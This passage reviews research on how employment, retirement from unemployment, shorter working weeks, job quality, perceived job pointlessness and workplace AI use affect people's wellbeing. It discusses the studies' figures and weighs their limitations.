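People who go straight from unemployment to a pension provide the sharpest test of the norm to work. In the norm theory's equation, U = u(wh + y) − v(h) + I, an unemployed person's hours (h) are zero both before and after retiring. Only other income (y) and the effect of meeting or breaking the norm (I) can change:

change in wellbeing = u(new y) − u(old y) + change in I

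If an unemployed person's income hardly changes at retirement, any large gain should come from I. The theory that work is a burden predicts little change, because the person has as much free time as before. Jahoda's theory also predicts little change, because a pension brings no timetable, colleagues or shared purpose. The norm theory predicts a clear rise in life satisfaction for the unemployed person, but little change for people who retire from a job, since they met the expectations for their group before and still do.

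In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tested these predictions with the German panel. Their 2011 working paper gives the figures in detail. They compared 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with about 2,100 who retired from a job between 1984 and 2009. All were at least 50 and did not intend to work again. The table shows averages from the last interview before retirement and the first one after. Income is monthly, in 2006 euros, adjusted for household size.

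| Measure | Employed, before | Employed, after | Unemployed, before | Unemployed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.17 | 7.16 | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Income | €1,944 | €1,880 | €1,208 | €1,283 |
| Satisfaction with health (0 to 10) | 6.01 | 6.15 | 5.27 | 5.46 |

The satisfaction of the unemployed rose by 0.35 points, or about 0.17 SD, and stayed near the new level for the following five years. Of this group, 43% became more satisfied and 27% less satisfied. Among people who left a job, as many became more satisfied as became less satisfied.

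The gain was mainly among men. After Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for changes in health, income and family, and for whether people had been looking for work, long-term unemployed men still gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. For women the difference was 0.03 points, although women who had also been unemployed earlier in life gained more. The norm theory can explain this pattern if Germans of that generation expected men, more than women, to have jobs.

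The retirees who had been unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied than the others. To find out whether unemployment had a lasting effect, the team looked at 258 of them who had still been working three years before they retired. While in work, they had averaged 6.31, compared with 7.29 for people who kept their jobs until retirement, so most of the gap was there before they became unemployed. They averaged 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 after retiring. When the team compared each person's answers over time, it found that the last spell of unemployment had no lasting effect after retirement.

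These people seem to have suffered less from unemployment than most. After adjusting for other changes, the team estimates that the last spell of unemployment lowered men's life satisfaction by 0.29 points. Clark and colleagues found a gap of about one point between employed and newly unemployed German men. Some may have seen their final years of unemployment as early retirement. Others may already have been less satisfied in their last year at work because they knew they would lose their jobs. Either way, the results may not apply to a 35-year-old who loses a job to AI.

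### The same test in ten countries

The economists Coen van de Kraats, Titus Galama, Maarten Lindeboom and Zichen Deng repeated the test with people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. The earliest age for a state pension differed between countries and birth years, so they could separate the effect of reaching it from the effect of growing older. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (2025), the share of unemployed men with depression fell by 23 percentage points after they reached that age, and did not fall before then. Chan and colleagues describe this as a 23% decrease among people in general, but the finding covers only unemployed men, and a fall of 23 percentage points is larger than a 23% decrease.

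The timing also fits the norm theory. USC Dornsife, where Galama also works, reports that distress among unemployed men fell by 18 points in the first year and by 37 points after five years. Over that time, more of their peers retired and more of the unemployed men began to describe themselves as retired. The economists found no improvement among employed men, unemployed women or people on disability benefits. Employed men were already meeting the expectation to work, and illness had already excused people on disability benefits from it.

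### Other explanations for the gain

Higher income can't explain much of the German result. The income of the unemployed rose by 6.2% when they retired. If life satisfaction rises by 0.2 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income, as in the earlier example, this income gain adds 0.2 × ln 1.062, or about 0.01 points.

A more secure income is harder to rule out as an explanation. A pension lasts for life, while officials can withdraw unemployment benefits, so Fryer's theory also predicts that people will feel better once they retire. But the European results suggest that income security isn't the whole explanation. A pension should make women's income more secure too, yet unemployed women's wellbeing did not improve. Among men, the improvement kept growing as their peers retired, even though a pension doesn't become more secure each year.

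Some of the gain from retiring could also come from no longer having to look for work. German retirees who had been job hunting just before retirement gained about 0.4 points more than others, though the difference could be due to chance. But from 1986 to 2008, unemployed Germans aged 58 or over could draw benefits without accepting job offers, so many were free of this pressure before they retired.

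Hetschko and colleagues assumed that people's daily routines stayed the same, without measuring them. New pensioners might have more company as their friends retire. But in the European study, men's mental health improved even though their leisure and social activities did not increase significantly.

Another possibility is that retirees stop wanting a job. Hetschko and colleagues suggest that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy, because they can still imagine returning to work. On this view, other people's opinions matter less than a person's own goals. The two are hard to separate because reaching pension age changes both what others expect of people and what people expect of themselves. Under shared abundance, a change in public attitudes might not help someone who still badly wanted a job.

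In the working paper, the team concluded that failing to meet the norm was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. In a later presentation, Hetschko and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent". They added that the gain was even larger among people who had no say over when they retired. Many long-term unemployed Germans had to claim a pension as soon as they qualified, yet they felt better. This counts against the idea that choice matters most, at least for people who had already lost their jobs.

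It is less clear whether younger people would benefit in the same way from a guaranteed income. Chan and colleagues note that many societies see retirement as a reward for a lifetime of work. A 30-year-old on a basic income would not have earned the same respect, and most of their peers might still have jobs.

### Homemakers

Homemakers have a recognised role without a wage, but not all of them want it. Chan and colleagues describe a study by Ciciolla, Curlee and Luthar (2017) of mothers with and without jobs. Their wellbeing depended more on whether their situation matched their wishes than on whether they had a job. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

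This fits the idea that choice matters, but unhappiness may also make a mother wish her life were different. Jahoda's theory could explain why the two kinds of mismatch were not equally bad, because a reluctant employee still has colleagues and a timetable. The results also fit the German panel, in which women out of the labour force were about as satisfied as women with jobs at the same income. That average probably combines women who were glad to be at home with others who were not.

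### Living on a partner's income

Even a contented homemaker runs a risk by depending on someone else's income. Sayer and colleagues (2011), cited by Chan and colleagues, found that having a job made women more likely to leave their marriages if they were unhappy, but not if they were satisfied. So a wife without an income may stay in an unhappy marriage because she can't afford to leave. Women's jobs had no comparable effect on whether men left.

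Divorce also hurts women more financially. Lin and Brown found that women's standard of living fell by 45% on average after a divorce past age 50, while men's fell by 21%. Many of these women had given up years of paid work to bring up children, and even those who had a job when they divorced often earned less as a result.

Financial dependence seems to trouble some men while the marriage lasts. In Syrda (2020), husbands who relied entirely on their wives' income were more distressed than those who earned about as much as their wives. The expectation that men should provide could explain both this and why Rohingya men gained more from a job than from cash.

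If people in the future depended on others for their income, surveys taken while the money was still coming might show that they were satisfied, even if they had no way to refuse worse terms. Marriage is an imperfect comparison because a wife can usually look for a job after a divorce, and people might not have that option if AI did most of the work.

### Guaranteed public jobs in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates, the government employed 90% of working citizens in 2001. These jobs were typically secure and well paid, with light workloads. Mikhaeil and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2025), cited by Chan and colleagues, found that public employees in Arab countries were happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees.

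This is weak evidence on whether guaranteed work is good for people, because the study compared two groups with jobs and can't show how public employees would have felt without one. They may have been happier because of the pay and security, which a basic income could also provide. Families with better education or connections may also have been more likely to get the public jobs. The study covers Arab countries generally, and most of them never had the Gulf's oil income. Chan and colleagues accept that the unusual pay and conditions may have raised wellbeing, and conclude only that state jobs are compatible with a good life.

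There is clearer evidence from the Gulf about the side effects of a generous guarantee. Many young citizens stayed unemployed while they waited for a government job, because private employers offered less. The generous government jobs raised their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept. The guarantee in Marienthal, which paid only the agreed minimum, did not keep people out of ordinary jobs.

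Gulf citizens also had little protection when the money ran short. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs and cut subsidies on necessities. When people protested, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression. A government that funded guaranteed jobs from AI profits could put its citizens in the same position.

### Volunteering

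Volunteering might provide some of the benefits of a job without the wage. Chan and colleagues report that older people who volunteer have higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose, and better physical and cognitive health. The benefits appear at about one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. They are greater for people who do a variety of activities and feel appreciated. Chan and colleagues infer that people may need far less organised activity than a full-time job provides.

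However, healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, and people who fall ill tend to stop. Researchers who follow the same people over time can adjust for earlier health, but not for everything that leads someone to sign up. The low threshold could itself be a sign of selection. If volunteers were simply healthier to begin with, an hour a week would be enough to identify them. If volunteering itself helped, people who did five hours a week might be expected to gain more than people who did one, unless the first hour or two provided most of the benefit.

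Randomly assigning people to volunteer could show whether volunteering itself improves wellbeing. Chan and colleagues list one trial that did this with retired people, by Jongenelis and colleagues (2022). However, the researchers describe their follow-up results as associations, which may partly reflect differences between the people who actually volunteered and those who didn't. In the 2023 camp trial, refugees assigned by lot to unpaid work got no measurable benefit from it, but they had not chosen the task. Nobody has shown whether volunteering would do as much for working-age adults who had a secure income and chose a cause they cared about.

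Many people also care for relatives after leaving a job. Chan and colleagues report that grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who bring up their grandchildren are under more stress and have lower wellbeing. In both American and Chinese studies, the strain was greater for grandfathers than for grandmothers.

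## Shorter hours and the quality of jobs

If retirees get most of the benefits of volunteering from an hour or two a week, people might also get most of the benefits of a job from far fewer than 40 hours. Studies that compare having a job with having none can't test this, and they don't separate good jobs from bad ones. A government choosing between shorter hours for everyone and a basic income for people without jobs would need to know how few hours still help, and how good the jobs have to be.

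### How few hours are enough

Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A shorter working week for everyone*, used yearly interviews with about 85,000 British people of working age to estimate how little paid work is enough to benefit wellbeing. Like the researchers who used the German panel, they compared people with themselves in other years, grouping jobs by weekly hours, up to 48. They held household income, health and family circumstances constant, so the estimates mostly exclude the effect of the wage.

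The table shows how much people's scores improved compared with having no job. Mental health is the GHQ-12 score (0 to 36), reversed so that higher is better, and life satisfaction runs from 1 to 7. "n.s." marks differences that could easily be due to chance. The study left out students and retirees, so the people out of the labour force were ill, on maternity leave or looking after family.

| Previous situation | Mental health, 1–8 hours | Mental health, 36–40 hours | Life satisfaction, 1–8 hours | Life satisfaction, 36–40 hours |
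|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | +1.11 | +1.78 | +0.52 | +0.40 |
| Unemployed women | +0.93 | +1.16 | +0.06 (n.s.) | +0.05 (n.s.) |
| Men out of the labour force | +0.38 (n.s.) | +0.64 (n.s.) | +0.34 | +0.30 |
| Women out of the labour force | +0.83 | +0.73 | −0.03 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) |

A job of up to eight hours a week gave unemployed men about 60% of the mental-health gain of a full-time job, and unemployed women about 80%. Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that the effective dose of paid work is about one day a week. The gain is modest, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 5 points. Women's life satisfaction hardly changed whatever hours they worked, as in the German panel.

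The evidence that one day of work a week is as good for mental health as five is weaker for men. Men working one to eight hours a week scored 0.67 points lower than full-time men. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points lower to 0.2 higher, and a 1.5-point shortfall would cancel most of the benefit of having a job. Men working 8 to 16 hours scored significantly lower than full-time men. The comparison also held job satisfaction constant, so it misses any effect hours have by changing how much people like their jobs.

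Nobody assigned these people their hours, so a man recovering from depression might take a job with few hours because he is getting better, and his improvement would then be wrongly attributed to the job. Kamerāde and colleagues found that wellbeing in one year mostly did not predict hours in the next, but this check can't detect a recovery that leads to a new job within the same year. They also measured changes over only about a year.

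In the first Rohingya camp trial, a surveying job that took under eight hours a week improved refugees' wellbeing, which supports the idea that small jobs help. But the refugees had little else to do.

If a one-day job does bring most of the benefit, Jahoda's theory can't easily explain why. Such a job provides only a fifth of the time structure and social contact of a full-time one, but it lets people say that they have a job. This suggests that the benefit comes from status and from meeting the social norm to work. If everyone worked one day a week, that would presumably be enough to meet the norm, but the British data come from a country where most people worked far more.

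Kamerāde and colleagues recommend sharing out work by shortening everyone's week, as Keynes suggested. If output per hour grows at a rate g each year, the hours needed to produce the same amount after t years are

hours = 40 ÷ (1 + g)^t

At the assumed productivity growth of 2.5% a year, a 40-hour week could fall to 32 hours in nine years and 20 hours in 28, with no loss of spending power. At 1% a year, reaching 32 hours would take about 22 years. AI could speed this up by raising productivity faster, if workers received the gains.

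### Four-day weeks on full pay

Recent trials have cut the hours of people who already had full-time jobs. A team led by the sociologist Wen Fan published the largest in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations shortened the working week for six months without cutting pay. The comparison group came from 12 organisations that kept their usual hours (Science Media Centre, *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*) and contained 285 people (Armitage, Souter and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*).

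Employees on shorter hours reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, while the comparison group did not change. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Average hours fell from 39.2 to 34.0, a cut of 13% rather than the 20% that "four-day week" implies. Fan's team attributed the gains mainly to better sleep, less fatigue and feeling more able to do their work. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that wellbeing was still high 12 months after the start and that more than 90% of the organisations kept the shorter week.

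The organisations volunteered, so they were probably better suited to shorter hours than most. They also spent about eight weeks before the trial cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the comparison organisations had been interested in the idea too, which makes the comparison fairer, but there were only 12 of them. Employees may also have exaggerated the benefits in the hope of keeping their day off. However, Armitage and colleagues note that the people whose hours fell most also improved most, although their employers may simply have run the trial best.

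*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of shorter hours on full pay. Only two were randomised, and both describe the same Swedish trial from 2005 and 2006. The researchers assigned 33 public-sector workplaces by lot to shorter hours or a comparison group, except for one that could join only the comparison group. For 18 months, staff in the shorter-hours group worked 25% fewer hours for the same pay, and their workplaces received money to hire extra people.

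The staff on shorter hours slept about 23 minutes longer on workdays. Women's stress ratings on those days fell from 3.5 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 9, while they stayed at about 3.3 in the comparison workplaces. Sleep quality and stress improved on days off as well. These effects are small, and the lottery may not have kept the groups comparable, because the analysis covered only 580 of the 919 employees in the trial. It included people in the shorter-hours workplaces only if their hours had fallen by a quarter, and those people may have differed from colleagues who couldn't cut their hours that much.

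Across the whole review, 9 of the 11 studies that measured mental health found improvements, as did 7 of the 12 that measured general health. All 11 studies of work-life balance found that it improved. Utzet and colleagues warn that researchers may have been more likely to report favourable results. A Swedish researcher quoted in Karlstad University's *Connection Between Reduced Working Hours, Improved Health, and Increased Work Ability* says that many trials, including her own, are small and lack a comparison group.

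Men and women use the extra time differently. When a Belgian women's organisation cut its week from 36 hours to 30, staff did more housework but felt less stress about it. In Britain's 2022 trial, men increased their time on childcare by 27% and women by 13%, but 68% of participants saw no real change in how they divided the housework.

These trials cut the working week from about 40 hours to about 30 or more, and none tested a two-day week. Much of the gain came from sleep and rest, which people without jobs already have time for. In hourly records of mood, people rate work lower than nearly everything else they do, which suggests that most would enjoy having less of it. The trials show that a full-time week is too long for many people, but not how far hours could fall before people began to lose the benefits of a job.

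### Laws that shorten the working week

Laws also affect firms and workers who did not volunteer, so they are a better guide to what a national policy would do. Researchers compare workers above the new limit with workers who were already below it:

effect of the law = change among workers above the limit − change among workers below it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that life satisfaction rises by 0.15 points in the first group and 0.10 in the second. The estimated effect is 0.05 points. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

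Portugal cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 in the late 1990s, and France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000. In *The Shorter Workweek and Worker Wellbeing* (2019), the economist Anthony Lepinteur found that the affected workers in both countries became more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure.

Effects on health in France were mixed. Utzet and colleagues describe a study of the state gas and electricity companies that compared 11,255 affected employees with only 352 others. Manual workers rated their health slightly worse after the change, while office workers' ratings did not clearly rise or fall. In another study, of private-sector workers, the reform improved young women's ratings of their health and worsened young men's, perhaps because the men thought their chances of promotion had fallen. Utzet and colleagues nevertheless say in their summary that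 no study found a significant negative result.

Japan and South Korea shortened the workweek by lowering the number of hours after which employers had to pay overtime. Japan went from 48 hours to 40 between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, and South Korea from 44 to 40, starting with large firms in 2004. In *Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?* (2017), Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee found signs that life satisfaction rose among the workers most likely to be affected. But Rudolf, who followed individual Koreans for *Work Shorter, Be Happier?* (2014), found no significant effect on job or life satisfaction, and suggested that employers had made people work harder in the remaining hours.

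Laws have done less for wellbeing than the trials, possibly because they leave employers free to demand the same output in less time. In the trials, the Swedish workplaces had money for extra staff, and Fan's organisations reorganised their work beforehand. The two kinds of study also measured different outcomes, and four fewer hours at work may improve someone's sleep without changing how satisfied they are with their life.

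### Whether a bad job is better than none

Senhu Wang, one of Kamerāde's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2019) that jobs in which people are disrespected or insecure do not bring the same benefits as others. Their data can't confirm this, because low pay and temporary contracts made little difference to the effect of working hours, and the survey did not measure most other features of a bad job.

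In *The psychosocial quality of work determines whether employment has benefits*, Butterworth, Leach and colleagues (2011) followed 7,155 working-age Australians through seven waves of a survey. They scored jobs on workers' control, the demands and complexity of the work, job security and fair pay. Unemployed people who moved into a high-quality job gained 3.3 points on a mental-health scale from 0 to 100. Those who stayed unemployed lost 1.0 point, and those who took a poor-quality job lost 5.6. The 4.6-point gap between the last two groups is about a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming an SD of 17.

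People rated both their jobs and their own mental health, so depression may have made some jobs look worse than they were. Chandola and Zhang (2017), in *Re-employment, job quality, health and allostatic load biomarkers*, avoided part of this problem by using physical measurements of health. They followed British adults who were unemployed in 2009–10 and counted how many of five faults each new job had: low pay, insecurity, little control, low satisfaction and anxiety. Nurses measured blood pressure, pulse and waist, and took blood samples. The researchers then counted how many of 12 measures fell in the riskiest quarter for each person. This count, called allostatic load, is a rough gauge of the wear that long-term stress causes.

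After adjustment for age, income, earlier health and other differences, people in jobs with at least two faults had counts about 1.7 times as high as people who were still unemployed. The unadjusted averages were 3.6 and 2.9, a ratio of only about 1.2. Poor initial health is unlikely to explain the result, because the people in bad jobs had started out physically healthier than those who stayed unemployed.

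But only 26 people in bad jobs had an allostatic load count, and nobody was measured before starting the job. The definition of a bad job was also broad, since a job already had two faults if the worker occasionally worried about it and had "some" influence over how to do it. The people who took these jobs had started with lower household incomes on average, and debts or other pressures that the survey did not record may have raised their stress.

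The two groups did not differ significantly in self-reported mental health. Chandola and Zhang also cite studies that found people in poor jobs were more satisfied with their lives than unemployed people. The norm theory could explain this, because even a bad job meets the expectation to work. A person might therefore be right to feel relieved at getting such a job, even if it slowly damaged their health.

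Neither study is an experiment, and the evidence of harm is stronger for mental health than for physical health. Still, the evidence undermines the claim that any job is better than none. This matters for a job guarantee, because a government can create jobs quickly by making them dull, insecure and closely supervised. The staff in Marienthal instead fitted the jobs to the people.

### How many jobs are pointless

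A job can be secure and well paid and still seem useless to the person doing it. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that a large and growing share of jobs are like this, especially in administration, finance and corporate law. He defined a bullshit job as one so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it can't justify its existence, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. His main numerical evidence was a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, and a Dutch poll that put the figure at 40%.

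Larger surveys found far fewer workers who considered their jobs useless. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Robert Dur and Max van Lent, 2019) analysed answers from over 100,000 workers in 47 countries. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, 2022) used a survey of European employees. *'Bullshit' After All?* (Simon Walo, 2023) found a higher share in American data.

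| Source | Workers | What the survey asked about | Share who saw their job as useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Britain | A meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Dur and van Lent | 47 countries | Whether the job is useful to society | 8%, and 17% unsure |
| Soffia and colleagues | European Union | How often people feel they do useful work | About 5% |
| Walo | United States | How often people feel they do useful work and benefit society | 19% |

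Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. A kitchen fitter may doubt that he contributes meaningfully to the world while knowing that his customers need kitchens. People may also be reluctant to call their own job useless, so the lowest figures could be too low.

The evidence for other parts of Graeber's theory is mixed. He thought pointless jobs were multiplying, but Dur and van Lent found no trend, and Soffia and colleagues found that the share of Europeans who thought their jobs useless had fallen from about 8% in 2005. Soffia and colleagues also found that cleaners and refuse collectors, whose work Graeber regarded as essential, were more likely than many office workers to feel useless. They attributed this feeling more to bad management and disrespect than to the work itself. Walo found that Americans in finance and sales were more likely than others to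 think their jobs useless, as Graeber would expect.

In all the surveys, people who think their jobs are useless have lower wellbeing. The surveys compare different people, so either could be the cause of the other. Unhappy people may find it harder to see the point of what they do.

All these surveys ask about whole jobs, but the same job can contain both useful and useless work. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. They said how far they agreed with five statements about each task, such as that it felt pointless or that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful but recording patients' information as less so.

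The ratings only rank tasks against each other, so they can't show what share of work is pointless. They may also partly reflect tedium rather than uselessness. Processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents were among the tasks rated most pointless, although borrowers and clients need someone to do them. For each standard deviation increase in how pointless a task seemed, workers' wish to hand it to AI rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Ghia and colleagues included only tasks that people do mainly on a computer, so their results don't cover the cleaners and refuse collectors who often reported feeling useless in the European survey.

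## What workers say about their jobs, and what AI has done to them so far

Workers who would gladly hand their most pointless tasks to AI may still want to keep their jobs. Two surveys in 2026 asked people what they value in their work and how they expect AI to affect it. Other researchers have studied whether AI has made jobs better or worse for people who already use it at work.

### What people say they work for

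Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, analysed answers that the polling organisation More in Common collected in June and July 2026 from 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, the company behind the review by Chan and colleagues, supported the survey, and Jacobs works there and at the University of Oxford. Of those with jobs, 81% were satisfied with them.

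Jacobs asked workers how important various things were to their working lives and grouped them by the motive they rated highest. The intrinsic group cared most about purpose, learning and contributing to society, the community group about belonging and meeting people, the status group about recognition, and the pay group about salary and benefits. The table also shows whether people in each group said they would quit for a guaranteed income, and how they said they would spend their time if they lost their job and had a basic income. They could choose several activities.

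| Main motive | Share of workers | Offer at which half would quit (% of pay) | Would refuse 120% of pay | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

The 26% figure for pay would be higher under other reasonable rules for breaking ties. Nearly a third of the workers in the table (2,000 of 6,224) gave the same top rating to two or three motives. Jacobs broke these ties in favour of the motive that fewer people rate so highly, so someone who rated both pay and purpose "very important" counted as intrinsic. If every tie had gone to pay, the pay group would have made up 58% of workers, which is an upper limit because some ties did not involve pay. The survey therefore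 shows that most people value something about their work at least as much as the money, but not that most people work mainly for other reasons.

Motives hardly varied with income or between office and manual workers, but they did vary by country. The pay group made up 38% of workers in the United States, 32% in Britain, 19% in Denmark and 15% in India. Jacobs notes that Denmark has the most generous safety net of the four, and people who worry less about money may find it easier to put other things first. India doesn't fit this explanation, but its sample came from an online panel that was 77% graduates.

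### What it would take to make them quit

Jacobs also asked workers whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income. The offers ranged from 60% to 120% of their current pay, in steps of 10 percentage points, and workers would keep benefits such as health care and pensions. Just over half said they would leave for 80% of their pay, and about three-quarters for 100%. One in five would not leave even for 120%. That share was 29% in India and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

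To interpret the answers, Jacobs uses a formula for the smallest income that would persuade someone to leave:

T = M + (N(job) − N(no job)) / α

T is that income, M is the person's pay, N(job) is the value of everything else the job gives them, N(no job) is the value of what they would have in its place, and α is how much an extra unit of money matters to them. If N(job) is greater than N(no job), the person will ask for more than their pay.

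The median worker would leave their job for 80% of their pay. For a woman who earns $60,000 a year, that is $48,000, so according to the formula, the rest of her job is worth $12,000 a year less to her than what she would have without it. Even in the intrinsic group, half would leave for 90% of their pay. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might fail to make up for what people lose with their jobs. If we take the answers literally, that is true of the quarter of workers who would refuse their full pay. The others would be at least as well off without their current job if they still received its full pay.

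People in the status group would quit for the least money, but 55% of them would then look for paid work or start a business. Jacobs suggests they would use the income as a safety net while they looked for something better. Many of those who would quit for little money seem to want a different job, so fewer people probably want to live without one than the survey results imply.

### Hypothetical answers and real choices

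What people say they would do, which economists call their stated preference, can differ widely from what they actually choose, their revealed preference. Three-quarters of the workers in Jacobs's survey say they would leave their jobs in exchange for full pay, yet surveys of lottery winners have found that 85% to 89% kept working.

Part of this gap comes from a difference in what people were offered. Lottery winners who keep working have both the prize and their wages, and most of the prizes were too small to live on for long. Jacobs's hypothetical payment went only to people who left their jobs. At 100% of pay, a worker on $60,000 would get $60,000 whether they stayed or left, so they would gain no extra income by staying. A true basic income of $60,000 would be paid either way, so the same worker would have $120,000 by staying. Far fewer people would probably quit for a basic income than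 Jacobs's figures suggest, at least while wages remained worth earning.

Hypothetical questions also produce errors. Jacobs warns that people may exaggerate their attachment to work because refusing an imaginary offer has no consequences. They may also underestimate what they would miss. Someone picturing life on full pay without working may think of a long holiday and forget that their friends would still be at work on a Tuesday morning. The two errors have opposite effects on the results, and the survey can't show which is larger.

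Expected pay rises don't seem to explain why people refused the offer. If they did, young workers should have held out for the most, since they have the most pay rises ahead of them. But among those who accepted an offer, workers under 30 wanted 73% of their pay on average, less than the 78% wanted by those aged 55 or over.

People's actual choices also vary with circumstances. About two-thirds of employees in the first Rohingya camp trial were willing to work an extra week without pay, compared with fewer than half in the second. And if Jahoda was right about why jobs help people, someone could be glad to quit and still end up worse off.

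### What Americans expect AI to do to work

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of American adults expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. It also found that 68% think most of the remaining jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% think most will be dull and unfulfilling.

In the survey, 65% agree that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can agree without expecting AI to make work less meaningful, and because the statement is about people in general rather than the person answering. When the centre asked more directly whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish over the next five years, 34% said harder and 26% said easier.

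In the Elon survey, 70% of workers said that paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Only a quarter of adults mentioned their job in the 17-country survey that Susskind cites. But the Elon survey asked only workers and named work in the question, while people in the 17 countries had to bring it up themselves.

People also seem less worried about their own jobs than about everyone else's. Half of American workers are very confident they can adapt their skills to changes in their current job, but 52% of adults think AI will leave most workers with little control over their futures. American and British workers in Jacobs's survey also thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves.

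### Wellbeing among people who use AI at work

Surveys of people already using AI give a less gloomy picture, though most compare different people at a single point in time. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) analysed a national survey of 6,238 workers and counted how many of 11 kinds of task, such as writing or data analysis, each person had done with AI. By March 2026 about half of employed Americans (51.7%) used AI for at least one of these. Life satisfaction was 0.11 standard deviations (SD) higher for each additional SD of AI use, and there was no clear link with mental distress. But heavier users were also more likely to feel lonely at least sometimes, by 13% (about 3 percentage points) per SD.

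Selection could explain the higher life satisfaction among people who used AI, 42% of whom had household incomes of $150,000 or more, compared with 17% of those who didn't use it. Bather and colleagues adjusted for income, education, occupation and remote work, but a survey can't record every difference between people with good jobs and everyone else. Selection is a weaker explanation for the loneliness, because well-paid and married people use AI more and tend to be less lonely. Bather and colleagues suggest that workers who ask a chatbot for help no longer ask a colleague. If so, AI may reduce social contact, one of Jahoda's latent benefits of work, even for people who still have jobs. But the link with loneliness is only just statistically significant, and it appeared only after the adjustments for income and education.

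*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found no link between AI use and job satisfaction among 5,742 employees in a 2023 national survey in Finland. People who used AI themselves were more enthusiastic and absorbed in their work, particularly if AI was essential to it. This may be partly because enthusiastic people are quicker to try new tools. The survey could easily have missed an effect on job satisfaction, because only 9% of employees used AI personally and fewer than 2% said without reservation that it was essential to their work.

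The Finnish team also followed people who had answered an earlier survey in 2018. Workers who had feared that technology would replace them were no more likely than others to later change occupation or lose their jobs. Such fears were no more common in 2023 than in 2018. The researchers suggest that Finland's strong safety net and high trust may have softened the effect of AI. It may also have been too early to see an effect.

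Other studies disagree about whether AI is good or bad for workers, partly because they count different things as AI. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found that exposure to AI went with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its measure included software that assigns people's work and tracks what they do. Unlike AI that helps a worker draft a letter, software that hands out shifts and times breaks takes away control, so Fryer's theory would predict harm from it. Bryson and colleagues also describe studies based on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. In some of these, satisfaction rose with moderate use of AI but was lower again with heavy use, perhaps because workers feared being replaced.

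Research on office computers went through a similar stage. A 1984 review that Rohenkohl and Clarke quote described "a mass of contradictory findings" about how computers affected job satisfaction.

### Following the same workers over time

Panel studies deal better with selection, but the main ones cover the years before ChatGPT. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) used the German panel from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found no significant effect on average wellbeing or mental health. Workers' health seemed to improve slightly, mainly among those without a degree. But when the economists measured exposure by workers' own reports of how much they dealt with AI, they found small falls in life and job satisfaction.

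The result therefore depends on how researchers measure exposure to AI. A measure based on occupation gives every bookkeeper the same score, including those who have never used an AI tool, which tends to hide any effect. Workers' own reports avoid this problem, but an unhappy worker may notice or resent the technology more.

Rohenkohl and Clarke describe an Australian panel study by Lordan and Stringer (2022) of jobs at risk of automation, meaning those with many routine tasks. Across the whole workforce, there was no significant link between holding such a job and life satisfaction. But in some industries, such as retail and public administration, workers in these jobs were less satisfied with their lives. The links were strongest among younger workers and among women in retail.

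In *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that workers had better mental health in Chinese cities where industry had adopted more AI. They attributed this to changes in wages and in how hard people had to work. Much of this technology runs factories, so the result is better evidence about industrial automation than about chatbots.

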